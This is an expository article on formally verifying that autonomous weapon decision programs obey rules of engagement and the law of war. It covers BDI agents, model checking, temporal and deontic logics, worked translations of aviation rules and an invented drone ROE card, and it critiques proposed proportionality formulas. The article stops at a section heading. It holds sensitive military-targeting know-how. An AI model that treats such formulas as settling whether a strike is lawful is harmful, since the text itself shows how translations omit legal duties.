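# Formal verification that autonomous agents follow rules of engagement

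## Rules of engagement, agent programs and formal proof

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to prove that a program, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. Some computer scientists apply it to autonomous systems, such as robots, drones and satellites whose software decides what to do without waiting for a human command. One possible use is military. If lawyers and engineers can translate the orders that control shooting into logic, software can check whether a weapon's decision program obeys those orders in every situation that its designers have described. Most published demonstrations concern civil machines, often simulated ones, so the military use is still largely a proposal.

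### Rules of engagement and the law of war

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that state when, where and how military units may use force. The US definition, reproduced in the Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), describes them as directives from a competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits under which American forces will start or continue combat. ROE reflect policy as well as law. A government may forbid attacks on a lawful target because it fears escalation or hostile opinion abroad, and it may withhold a weapon that the law allows. American forces follow standing ROE, most of them secret, which the defence secretary and commanders supplement for a theatre, a mission or a single operation. Those supplements never limit a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit.

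The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains an unclassified menu of rules that any state can adapt. It notes that ROE are binding commands in some countries' armed forces and only guidance in others. It also states that missions and tactical instructions come from operations orders, not from ROE.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which soldiers more often call the law of armed conflict, comes from treaties and custom and binds every party to a conflict, whereas ROE come from one side's own chain of command. The *Frequently asked questions* of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describe IHL as a set of rules that seeks to limit the effects of armed conflict by protecting people who take no part in the fighting and by restricting the means and methods of war. ROE may be stricter than the law but, as Cole and colleagues stress,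 never looser. Some states, for instance, accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law would allow. A program can therefore act lawfully and still break its ROE. It can also follow its ROE and still break the law, if the ROE omit a legal duty that their drafters took for granted, so a proof about the ROE alone does not settle the legal question.

Three principles of IHL come up constantly in this work. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* gives their wording from the ICRC's study of customary law.

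Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a person's status can change during an engagement.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack that the attacker may expect to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *The principle of proportionality*, by the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, counts this among the hardest rules to apply because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have little to do with each other.

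Precautions are duties of care before and during an attack. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give effective warning unless circumstances prevent it. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

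### Programs that act on beliefs and goals

To check decisions against rules like these, engineers need a program whose decisions they can inspect. Papers in this field usually use a BDI agent, a program whose choices are written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the information the program holds about itself and its surroundings, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A program "believes" a statement if it is in its stored list of beliefs, even if the statement is false. None of these terms implies that the program has a mind.

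*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) explains BDI programs with a plan for getting lunch. The trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money and does not believe it has food. The body of the plan is a sequence of steps: take on the goal of going to the shop, buy food, take on the goal of going home, eat, and record the new belief that it has eaten. A BDI program consists largely of plans in this form, with a mechanism for choosing among them when several apply. A plan for a weapon would have the same form. Its trigger might be the goal of engaging a target, its condition that the agent believes it has authorisation, and its action the command to fire.

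BDI programs are attractive because a reader can find out why the program did something by looking up which plan it chose and which beliefs met the plan's condition. Neural networks have no written plans or beliefs to look up. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends using them only for tasks that suit them, such as recognising objects in camera images, and leaving high-level decisions to a symbolic BDI program.

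That advice presupposes a layered design, which many autonomous systems have. At the bottom is the hardware that senses and moves. Above it, continuous controllers, such as the autopilot on an unmanned aircraft, make constant small corrections. The decision layer at the top picks a destination, passes it down, and acts again only when something unexpected happens or a new choice comes up. The perception layer, made up of the sensors and the classifiers that interpret their data, passes information upward as beliefs about the outside world.

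This division into layers makes proof practical. Fisher and colleagues note that a decision layer rarely uses exact sensor values. Instead, it receives an alert when a value crosses a threshold, so it works with yes-or-no facts, while the physical conditions beneath it vary over an enormous, perhaps infinite, range. They therefore assign formal verification to the decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation to the controllers, and physical trials to the hardware. A proof about the decision layer assumes that the other two layers behave correctly and that the sensor reports are true.

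### Testing, simulation and proof

Testing means running the real system and observing what it does. It is the only method that involves the actual world, but trials with robots are slow to set up, and early ones can injure the testers. Simulation replaces the world with software and allows many more runs. Even a crude simulator can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study of one robot in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had appeared in field tests. However, both methods show only what happened in the runs that somebody chose to make.

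A proof covers every case in the model, but only those cases. Model checking produces such a proof automatically, using a tool that explores every reachable state of a model or program to see whether a stated property holds. For example, an invented program has three yes-or-no inputs: whether it believes it has authorisation, whether it believes it has identified the target as a military objective, and whether it believes civilians are near. These inputs give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. The correct version fires only if it believes that it has authorisation, that it has identified the target as a military objective, and that no civilians are near. In the faulty version, a programmer has left the authorisation test out of the plan.

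| Authorised | Identified | Civilians near | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | holds fire | holds fire |
| yes | yes | no | fires | fires |
| yes | no | yes | holds fire | holds fire |
| yes | no | no | holds fire | holds fire |
| no | yes | yes | holds fire | holds fire |
| no | yes | no | holds fire | **fires** |
| no | no | yes | holds fire | holds fire |
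| no | no | no | holds fire | holds fire |

The property to check is that the program never fires unless it believes it is authorised. The checker goes through all eight rows and finds no violation in the correct version. For the faulty version, it returns the sixth row as a counterexample, a situation in which the property fails. A tester who picked four of the eight rows at random would miss that one half the time.

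The problem is harder when the inputs can change while a plan is running. Suppose the plan is to aim and then fire, and the program tests its condition only when it selects the plan. With eight possible situations at each step, there are now 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. The condition holds at the first step in only one situation, and any of the eight can follow it. In four of those eight, somebody has withdrawn the authorisation and the program fires anyway. The table could not have exposed this fault, because each row describes a single moment. Testing the condition again immediately before firing fixes it.

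Real programs have far more than three inputs, and they also carry memory from one step to the next. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give more than a million cases at each step. This growth, called state explosion, is the main practical limit on the method. A checker can still cover runs of unlimited length, because a program with finitely many states must eventually return to a state that the checker has already examined and need not explore again.

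Theorem proving and runtime verification are closely related to model checking. Theorem proving builds a mathematical argument, usually with software help, and can handle infinitely many states, but it requires more skill than model checking. Runtime verification uses a monitor to compare the working system's behaviour with the specification as events occur. It gives no guarantee in advance, but it can detect when the world has departed from the model, which no design-stage check can do.

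### Stating a property

Engineers write properties in temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. "Always", with the symbol □, means at this and every later moment of a run. "Eventually", with the symbol ◇, means at some moment, now or later. For agents, Fisher and colleagues use a version with further operators, or modalities, that refer to the program's own contents. B means that the agent believes something and A that it does something, in the sense of carrying out an external action; two others cover its goals and its intentions. The property from the example becomes

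□ (A fire → B authorised)

and reads: always, if the agent fires, then it believes it is authorised.

A program that never fires satisfies this formula. Prohibitions alone cannot show that a system is useful, so specifications usually also include "eventually" properties, for example that an agent which believes it has received a recall order will eventually turn back. A checker can refute an "always" property by finding a single moment that violates it. To refute an "eventually" property, it has to find a run in which the awaited event never happens, typically because the program can repeat a loop forever. The plain "eventually" operator sets no deadline, so an agent that turned back a year later would still satisfy the property. A specifier who needs a time limit has to use a timed logic.

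Properties written with the modality B concern what the agent believes, and those beliefs may be wrong. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a search robot in a disaster area. Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must believe either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. It may satisfy this property and still abandon someone under the rubble whom its sensors missed. Another example is a satellite that should keep to a set path. Nobody can prove that it will stay there, since a leaking fuel line may push it off, but the team could prove that once the satellite believes it has left the path, it eventually forms the intention to return. Their general aim is an agent that never intends anything it believes will lead to a bad outcome. This guarantee covers the agent's choices, and claims about actual outcomes need other kinds of evidence. They defend the restriction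 because no model of the world is exact, and add that we judge people in a similar way, by whether they made the safest decision they could with the information they had. The comparison is fair but limited, since a decision that meets this standard can still harm someone.

Failed proof attempts can be as useful as successful ones. When the team tried to prove that the satellite would always return to its path under suitable conditions, the checker found several bugs. In one, an order to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

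"Verification" here means checking a program against a written specification. The word has other meanings in this field, which cause confusion when engineers and diplomats meet. In arms control it means checking whether states keep a treaty, through inspections, declarations and satellite images. In the law of precautions it means making sure that a target is a military objective. Engineers also separate verification from validation, which means checking whether the specification itself was the right one. Luckcuck repeats the old formula that verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation "Am I building the right product?". A weapons review, the legal examination of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of its parties, has to cover both.

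### From the ethical governor to verified agents

The military proposals came first. In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to block unlawful attacks. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It was named after the governor that kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's version stored the law of war and the ROE as logical constraints, and it allowed an attack only if no prohibition applied and some order required the attack. It then searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage. The prototype ran in simulation. In one scenario an armed drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

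Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, classes Arkin's work among constraint-satisfaction techniques, which specify what must not happen, and contrasts these with rules, which typically specify what a system may do in a given context. The first rule-based governor, in 2006, used formal logic, and its builders found that even simple contradictions among the rules made guarantees hard to obtain. Nallur also doubts that any known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin's prototype supports this doubt, because it assessed proportionality with a table of hypothetical values that matched levels of military necessity to tolerable levels of damage. A governor is also a program that somebody has to check. Luckcuck notes that software monitors in general shift the burden of verification to a component that is probably simpler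 but raises similar problems.

A group at the University of Liverpool, some of whose members later worked at Manchester, looked for a way to check an agent's decision-making program before it is used. They wrote agents in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language, and built Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for programs written in it. From about 2011 they used both to check a simulated unmanned aircraft against a few of Britain's Rules of the Air. By 2016 Louise Dennis and others had extended the approach to ethical choices, checking that an aircraft's program picks the plan that breaks the fewest ethical rules when every plan breaks some. Nallur objects that such a proof assumes a context that the designers have foreseen and a single plan that could apply. The point about context is sound and applies to every result of this kind, but the point about a single plan is hard to reconcile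 with a program that chooses between plans.

Arkin's governor was a military proposal, which the US Army helped to fund, and he tested it on a simulated weapon. The Liverpool and Manchester demonstrations were civil and covered a rescue robot, a satellite and an unmanned aircraft in civil airspace. None of this work proved anything about a fielded weapon. The checking technique works the same way whether a property concerns turning right or opening fire, so it should carry over to weapons. It is less certain that the rules will, and outsiders have had little chance to find out. The Rules of the Air are public, but almost everyone who reviewed the drafts of the handbook by Cole and colleagues believed that real ROE must stay classified.

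## Writing rules of engagement and the law of war as checkable statements

Lawyers and commanders write ROE in ordinary language, but a model checker needs them as formulas, so someone has to translate them. The checker's proofs then apply to the translation, and not necessarily to the original rules. No team appears to have published a translation of real ROE, so the best record of what happens to a rule during translation comes from civil aviation.

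### From the Rules of the Air to formulas

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote twenty-three properties for a simulated civil aircraft whose decision layer, the Executive, is a Gwendolen program. Some of the properties come from Britain's Rules of the Air, and the rest come from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before take-off. The team printed each formula beside the original requirement and the assumptions under which they consider the translation adequate, so a reader can see what changed.

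Three of the rules concern collisions. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. A commander must take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. And nobody may fly so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision. All three became the same formula:

□ (B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

Whenever the Executive believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency-avoidance phase of flight.

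The formula omits the right turn. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner, a separate program, will steer right once the Executive has changed phase, but the proof would still hold if the planner always steered left. The formula also reduces "all possible measures" to a single measure, because the Executive has no other in this design. If engineers later gave the aircraft a way to warn the other pilot, the formula would no longer cover the rule. The ban on flying too close has changed the most. The formula only requires the Executive to react to what it believes, so an aircraft that never noticed the intruder could hit it and still satisfy the formula. The team closes this gap by assuming that the sensors detect every intruder. The formula also sets no deadline for the change of phase.

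Other translations went as follows.

| Requirement | Formula, in words | Left out or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| No taxiing at an aerodrome without permission from the person in charge or the control unit on watch | If it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has taxi clearance (with similar formulas for lining up and taking off) | Who gave the clearance; that the flight controls carry out the manoeuvre that the Executive ordered |
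| No flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, except with the aviation authority's written permission | If it believes the sensor has raised the 500-foot alert, and does not believe it is on the ground, taking off or landing, it eventually believes it is in emergency avoidance | The written permission; the distance, which the sensor measures |
| No departure for a controlled aerodrome that the aircraft cannot reach by radio, if the forecasts that it is "reasonably practicable" to obtain show poor visibility or low cloud | If it believes it is waiting on the ramp and that these conditions hold, it always believes it is waiting on the ramp | How hard to look for a forecast; the figures for visibility and cloud |
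| Pay attention to instructions from air traffic control | Again and again, without end, it believes it has polled the air traffic control subsystem | How often; whether it obeys what it hears |

An omission can make a formula stricter or looser than its rule, and a reviewer needs to know which. Without the clause about written permission, the 500-foot formula is stricter, so a program that passes it also obeys the rule but can't make some flights that the authority would have allowed. Without the right turn, the head-on formula is looser, and a program can pass it while breaking the rule. For ROE, a formula that is too strict rules out some permitted missions, while passing one that is too loose doesn't guarantee that the agent follows the rules.

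The weather formula is stricter than the rule, which the team does not mention. It has one "always" at the front and another after the arrow, so a single bad forecast keeps the aircraft on the ground for the rest of the run. A program that waited for the fog to lift before departing would violate the formula even though it obeyed the rule. The rule also contains the phrase "reasonably practicable", which is close in meaning to "feasible" in the law of precautions. The translation uses whatever forecast the program already has and omits the duty to look for a better one.

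Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, put the length of the Rules of the Air at some 15,000 words and judge it impractical to formalise them all. They also found the same trouble with vague words in road rules. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, had to supply their own definition of the "reasonable care" that drivers owe one another. Critics replied that the resulting rules keep a car from being to blame for accidents but don't ensure that it avoids them. Another team, formalising German overtaking law, had to decide what it means to "endanger" a following vehicle. In both cases the engineers had to make a legal decision before they could write any logic. States have yet to make many such decisions for weapons. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from the United Nations disarmament research institute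 (UNIDIR), offers them scenarios for refining their interpretations of how the law applies.

### An invented ROE card

Suppose an armed drone carries this card, which is invented and much shorter than a real one:

1. Engage only a target that you have positively identified as a military objective.
2. Engage only with current authorisation from a human commander.
3. Do not engage a target within 500 metres of a site on the no-strike list.

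A first translation, with t standing for a particular target, might be:

□ (A fire(t) → B identified(t))

□ (A fire(t) → B authorised(t))

□ (A fire(t) → B clear(t))

The letter t requires the identification and the authorisation to apply to the same target. Without it, a program that had identified one truck and held authorisation for another could fire at either. If a checker handles only a fixed list of targets, the engineers write out each formula once for each target.

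The formal version of Rule 1 omits the word "positively", which expresses a standard of evidence on a real card. Here, the perception layer sets that standard through the confidence it requires from a classifier before passing the belief upward. The engineers could set this threshold at 60 per cent or 99 per cent without changing the formula. A commander who cares about the standard has to specify it separately, as a requirement on the classifier.

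Rule 2 contains the word "current", which has several possible meanings. If it means that the commander has not withdrawn the authorisation, the specification needs another formula:

□ (B revoked(t) → (B renewed(t) R ¬A fire(t)))

The program holds the beliefs "revoked" and "renewed" only for the step in which the message arrives. R is the "release" operator, and ¬ means "not". After a revocation, the program must not fire, up to and including the step in which a renewal comes. If no renewal ever comes, it must never fire. The more familiar "until" operator would also require that a renewal eventually come, so the check would fail whenever a commander sent no further message. The added formula catches a program that records the revocation but does not delete the old authorisation.

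If a "current" authorisation is one no more than ten minutes old, plain temporal logic cannot express the requirement, because it counts steps and doesn't measure time. Engineers can either use a timed logic or add a timer that gives the agent a new belief when the authorisation expires, as the aircraft's sensor did with its 500-foot alert. If they add a timer, the verification must also assume that the timer works correctly.

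Jamming exposes a weakness in both formulas for rule 2. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. If jamming blocks the revocation, the drone still treats its authorisation as valid and satisfies everything written so far. If the rule is supposed to guarantee that the commander still consents, the program needs a positive sign of consent, such as a renewal received within the last minute, and cannot rely on silence.

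### Not believing, and believing not

The same trap lies in rule 3, where it is easier to overlook. A programmer could write the condition as "fire only if you do not believe a listed site is near":

□ (A fire(t) → ¬B near(t))

In English this sounds almost the same as "fire only if you believe that no listed site is near". The two differ when the program has no information. In Webster and colleagues' notation, ¬B p reads "the agent does not believe p", which for a BDI program comes down to p being absent from its stored beliefs. The four possible states of the database give these results:

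| What the program's database contains | "Does not believe a site is near" | "Believes no site is near" |
|---|---|---|
| An entry that a site is near | blocks firing | blocks firing |
| An entry that no site is near | allows firing | allows firing |
| No entry about sites | **allows firing** | blocks firing |
| Both entries | blocks firing | **allows firing** |

The third row is the dangerous one. If the no-strike list fails to load, the database is empty and the drone may fire at anything. A model checker would correctly report that the program satisfies the formula. The fourth row looks like a curiosity, but two sensors that disagree could produce it, so a careful specifier asks for both conditions:

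□ (A fire(t) → (B clear(t) ∧ ¬B near(t)))

The symbol ∧ means "and". Even this can fail if the program arrives at "clear" lazily. A plan that searches the list, finds nothing and records "clear" will do the same with an empty list. The specification therefore also has to say what "clear" rests on, for example

□ (B clear(t) → (B listLoaded ∧ B located(t)))

so that the program may hold the belief only while it also believes that it has loaded the list and knows where the target is.

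"Does not believe" is a safe condition when missing information leads to the cautious action. The 500-foot formula for the civil aircraft uses it for the phases on and near the ground, so an aircraft with no recorded belief about its phase of flight counts as flying and has to avoid the obstacle. On the ROE card, the same wording leads the agent to release a weapon when information is missing.

### Turning the law of targeting into tests

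The card covers identification, authority and a fixed distance, but not whether the civilian harm would be excessive or whether a less harmful attack was available, which are harder to write down. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) make the most detailed attempt to do so in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, which describes a hypothetical targeting system and leaves open what kind of weapon might carry it. They start by reducing NATO's targeting procedure to six steps and recording which legal tests belong to each.

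| Step | What happens | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal analysis | The commander takes over objectives set at a higher level | None |
| Target analysis | Staff identify possible targets and estimate advantage and harm | Distinction; choice of the less harmful target |
| Capability analysis | They compare weapons, ammunition and ways of delivering them | Proportionality; minimisation of harm; prohibited weapons |
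| Capability assignment | They match the chosen means to the target | The earlier tests again, in more detail |
| Execution | The unit carries out the attack | The earlier tests again, until it can no longer recall the weapon |
| Assessment | Staff examine the effects | Recording and investigating violations |

The proposed system has two halves. The cognitive half, which may use neural networks, generates possible attacks, predicts their results and scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians. The reasoning half applies the legal tests to those scores. It is meant to consist of explicit rules, because somebody may later have to justify the attack. Only the reasoning half resembles the decision layers that model checkers can handle. Much of the cognitive half is assumed, including a function that lists the available attacks and another that removes every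 attack aimed at a protected person or object. The proposal acknowledges that recognising a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities is much harder than telling a military aircraft from a civil one.

Since nobody knows the results of an attack beforehand, the system uses expected scores. It multiplies the score of each reasonably likely result by its probability and adds the products. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, states the tests most clearly. Here, MA stands for the military advantage of an attack and IH for its incidental harm to civilians.

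- **Choice of target**, from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I: if two targets offer a similar MA, select the one with the lower IH.
- **Proportionality**: an attack is legal if IH / MA ≤ p, and otherwise illegal. The number p marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.
- **Minimisation**: select the attack with the lowest IH / MA.

In both papers, the system also tests each attack against weapons treaties and the commander's goals, which are expressed as minimum scores. An attack has to pass all five tests. If several attacks pass, the system ranks them by military advantage.

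### The tests applied to three attacks

This example uses three invented options. Option A drops a large bomb on a command post in a town by day. Option B fires a small missile at the same post at night. Option C destroys an empty truck on a road outside the town.

Destroying the post is worth 80 points of advantage. The bomb is certain to destroy it, while the missile has a 75 per cent chance, so B's expected advantage is 0.75 × 80 = 60. B has an 80 per cent chance of causing 5 points of civilian harm and a 20 per cent chance of causing 40, so its expected civilian harm is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12. Let p be 0.5, let the commander's goal be an advantage of at least 30, and suppose no treaty prohibits any of the weapons.

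| | A: large bomb | B: small missile | C: empty truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage (MA) | 80 | 60 | 2 |
| Expected harm (IH) | 48 | 12 | 0.2 |
| IH / MA | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Choice of target | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportionality (at most 0.5) | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Minimisation (lowest ratio) | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| Goal (advantage of at least 30) | pass | pass | **fail** |

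Attacking the truck would achieve almost nothing but also do almost no harm, so it does best on the minimisation test. The goal threshold excludes it, as intended. Option B is proportionate and reaches the goal, but it fails the minimisation test because the truck does better, so no option passes every test. Zurek and colleagues write that an empty result means that no attack could both meet the goals and comply with the law, which is false in this example.

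The error arises because the system applies each test separately to the full list of options. If it first removed the attacks that miss the goal, minimisation would compare only A with B and choose B. Options that use prohibited weapons must also be removed first, since one could otherwise win the minimisation test and then fail the treaty test, leaving no option that passes both. The error at least makes the system hold fire, but a checker that tests only for unlawful attacks would therefore miss it. The checker could detect it by also verifying that the system eventually attacks when a lawful option exists.

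Minimising a ratio also doesn't always minimise harm. Suppose there is an option D, a more accurate missile that is certain to destroy the post at an expected harm of 15. Its ratio is 15 / 80, or about 0.19, so the test selects D and rejects B, which would harm fewer civilians. Kwik and colleagues can point out that the duty extends only to feasible measures, and that a commander may refuse a precaution that sacrifices too much advantage. That would permit a commander to choose D, but the test also bars the commander from choosing B.

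The 2023 article contains a plainer mistake. It replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being that falls as harm rises, and states the proportionality test as "advantage is at most p times civilian well-being". Read literally, this rejects an attack if its military advantage is too high. If well-being is 1 divided by harm, the test amounts to MA × IH ≤ p. With p at 0.5, the attack on the truck passes at 0.4, and both attacks on the command post fail. If the truck's military value were doubled, the attack on it would also fail, at 0.8, though the harm would be the same. The surrounding prose states the rule correctly, so this is presumably a slip, but a model checker would prove compliance with the printed formula as readily as with the correct one. Trying a formula on a few cases with known answers, as here, takes little effort and can find such errors before anyone runs a proof.

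There is little evidence that anyone has run these tests on a machine. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*, a six-page conference paper by Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues (2022), presents a formal model and "an experimental verification" of a system that controls compliance. An experiment is a test, and nothing in that description amounts to a proof. Kwik and colleagues leave the formal and legal verification of the reasoning half to future work, and propose judging the cognitive half statistically, by the accuracy of its sensors and predictions.

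Later research has mostly taken other approaches. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests the targeting choices of large language models against the law of war, again by running cases. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can only partially assess military AI, and that the opacity of such systems makes evaluation even less reliable. Opacity is a greater problem for learned components than for a short list of explicit rules. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a model check of a program against ROE for lethal force.

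### Whether "excessive" can be a number

Many lawyers would reject the proportionality test even with its formula corrected. The law prohibits "excessive" harm and requires "feasible" precautions without giving a figure for either, and it judges a decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. A policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), warns that software that helps choose targets may reduce proportionality to computation and sideline legal reasoning and ethical deliberation. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the habit of quantifying such decisions back to the Vietnam War. It also stresses that commanders must fully meet their duties of constant care and precaution before and during any weighing of harm against advantage, so a system that starts with the ratio takes these duties out of order.

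Zurek and colleagues accept much of the premise. They write that every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, and a simple formula captures that. It is far less clear whether a health worker's death weighs more than a farmer's, or how a museum full of art compares with a hotel full of guests. If the enemy's high command were meeting in either building, equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack it.

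They use this looseness to defend their approach. A human commander only has to state the expected advantage and the expected harm and argue that the balance was reasonable, without giving the exact weight assigned to each waiter in the hotel. They argue that the law should therefore not require more transparency from the scoring half of a machine, as long as the tests that use the scores are explicit. People would still supply the judgement, either by entering the scores themselves or by labelling the examples from which the machine learns to score. They call this scoring the most controversial element of their approach, and harder than the balancing itself. They leave open whether labelling examples in advance counts as human control, but insist that the commander remains responsible however much the machine does.

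The reply is fairly convincing about the scores but weak about p. Human staff already use software to estimate civilian harm before many attacks, but the formula also requires them to set a number for "excessive" in advance. That number alone can determine the decision. At p = 0.5 the large bomb is unlawful, and at p = 0.7 it would be lawful. If reasonable commanders disagree about such cases, any single value of p makes one of their opinions the rule. Lowering p until almost every commander would agree makes the test safer, but the test then expresses a policy stricter than the law. ROE may lawfully contain such a policy, but a proof would show compliance only with the policy.

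American forces once used a number in this more modest way. A "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept in a planned strike before asking a higher authority. It decided who had to approve the strike and was not meant to define what was lawful. Such a rule translates easily:

□ (A fire(t) → (B harmBelowCutoff(t) ∨ B higherApproval(t)))

where ∨ means "or". Critics argued that the figure still anchored people's sense of how much harm was acceptable, and by 2018 the Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine. A formula of this kind avoids defining "excessive", but it does not escape that criticism.

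Another approach is to leave the weighing to a person and verify only that it took place. The program may fire only if it believes that a commander has judged this attack proportionate, and only while its own estimate of harm stays at or below the figure the commander saw. The word "feasible" can sometimes be handled in the same way. For instance, the duty to warn civilians does not apply when a warning would ruin the attack, so a specification can require the program to believe either that somebody has given a warning or that a commander has ruled one out. These formulas are easy to check because the difficult word is now part of what the program believes, and a person is responsible for that belief.

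Gunneflo and Noll, writing about decision-support software in 2023, question how sharp the contrast is between human judgement and machine arithmetic. They argue that proportionality has changed from a discretionary judgement within particular rules into a general method of cost-benefit compromise, which is why AI fits it so well. If they are right, refusing to encode p would not by itself restore the older kind of judgement.

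Kwik and colleagues note that proportionality and minimisation do not apply when no civilians can be affected, for instance when a weapon operates only in a purely military environment. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), fielded autonomous weapons have generally been used against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. A specification for such a weapon could omit the disputed number p. The ICRC also reports that the limits on where and against what these weapons operate are loosening, which would make p necessary again.

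### Choosing a logic

Even rules without a disputed word may not fit the logic that a checker accepts. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, lists the heterogeneity of rules among the main obstacles to building a weapon that follows the laws of war, along with semantic variation and the need for global reasoning. Different kinds of rule suit different logics:

| Kind of rule | Invented example | Logic that states it directly |
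|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never fire without authorisation | Linear temporal logic, used in the formulas above |
| Deadline | Turn back within 60 seconds of a recall | Timed logics, such as metric temporal logic |
| Standing possibility | It must always remain possible to break off the attack | Computation tree logic |
| Comparison of whole runs | Take the route that endangers the fewest civilians | Logics for hyperproperties |
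| Permission | You may engage vehicles in zone 4 | Deontic logic |
| Duty after a breach | If you have hit a protected site, cease fire and report | Deontic logic |
| Exception | Do not engage near a listed site unless brigade approves | Defeasible logic |

Sogokon and colleagues explain the limits of the temporal logics. Linear temporal logic formulas are evaluated on one run at a time, so they can require a drone to turn back but cannot express that turning back always remains possible. Computation tree logic can express this because it has operators for "along every path" and "along at least one path", but it cannot express that the system eventually settles into some state for good. Timed logics put time bounds on "always" and "eventually". They also handle continuous quantities, so the 500 metres of rule 3 could appear in the formula as a distance rather than as the yes-or-no belief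 the card had to use.

The requirement to endanger the fewest civilians is a hyperproperty, meaning that nobody can judge it from a single run. A record of one flight shows how many people it endangered, but only a comparison with other possible flights shows whether a better route existed. The minimisation test avoids this difficulty by having the program list its options and store a score for each. Comparing the options then involves only the program's beliefs at one moment, which ordinary logic can express. However, the proof covers only the options that the program lists.

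Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It separates these from what happens, so an obligation can hold even while somebody violates it. Temporal logic has no natural way to express permission. "You may engage vehicles in zone 4" does not require any conduct, so a program that never fires is consistent with it. A checker can only confirm that some run exists in which the program engages a vehicle there. Temporal logic can state the duty to report a hit on a protected site, but it treats the hit as one more event. Deontic logic can treat the hit as a breach of the duty not to strike the site, and the report as a second-best duty that arises from that breach. Logicians have argued for decades about how to represent such duties, because the simplest systems derive contradictions from a few ordinary sentences about duties and breaches.

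Defeasible logic deals with rules that hold unless something overrides them. Its rules lead to provisional conclusions, and a priority relation decides which rule prevails when two conflict. "Do not engage near a listed site" can stand as written, with "brigade may approve an engagement near a listed site" added as a stronger rule. In temporal logic the exception has to go inside the formula:

□ (A fire(t) → (B clear(t) ∨ B brigadeApproval(t)))

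If a later order bars brigade from approving attacks near hospitals, the specifier has to add an exception to the exception in the formula. After several such orders, few lawyers could match the formula to the text. Defeasible rules are closer to how people write ROE, in which supplements modify standing orders. Their weakness, as in the empty-database problem, is that a conclusion may depend on the absence of an overriding rule or fact. If the message that forbids attacks near hospitals never arrives, the program concludes that brigade's approval is sufficient.

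Zurek and colleagues considered systems that weigh arguments for and against an action, but used plain logical formulas instead. Formulas were enough because targeting law already prescribes a fixed series of tests before an attack, and they are also faster to evaluate. This approach is reasonable for the tests they chose, but it suits rules of engagement less well because commanders keep adding permissions and exceptions.

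In practice, the choice of notation may depend on readability. Sogokon and colleagues report that practitioners find logical notation counter-intuitive. They cite the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors, which becomes an unwieldy formula in linear temporal logic. "No more than two shots between authorisation and the next report" has the same structure. One remedy is to write rules in a restricted form of English that software, such as NASA's FRET, can translate into logic. A military lawyer could review rules in that form, although someone would still have to check that they mean the same as the original order.

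The logics can also work together. AJPF has no operators for obligation or exceptions, but a team could keep the ROE in a deontic or defeasible rule base, let a separate program draw the conclusions, and pass them to the agent as beliefs. The property to check would then be

□ (A fire(t) → B permitted(t))

and not "fire only if you do not believe it is forbidden", because a rule base that had crashed would forbid nothing.

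## Model checking the program that decides

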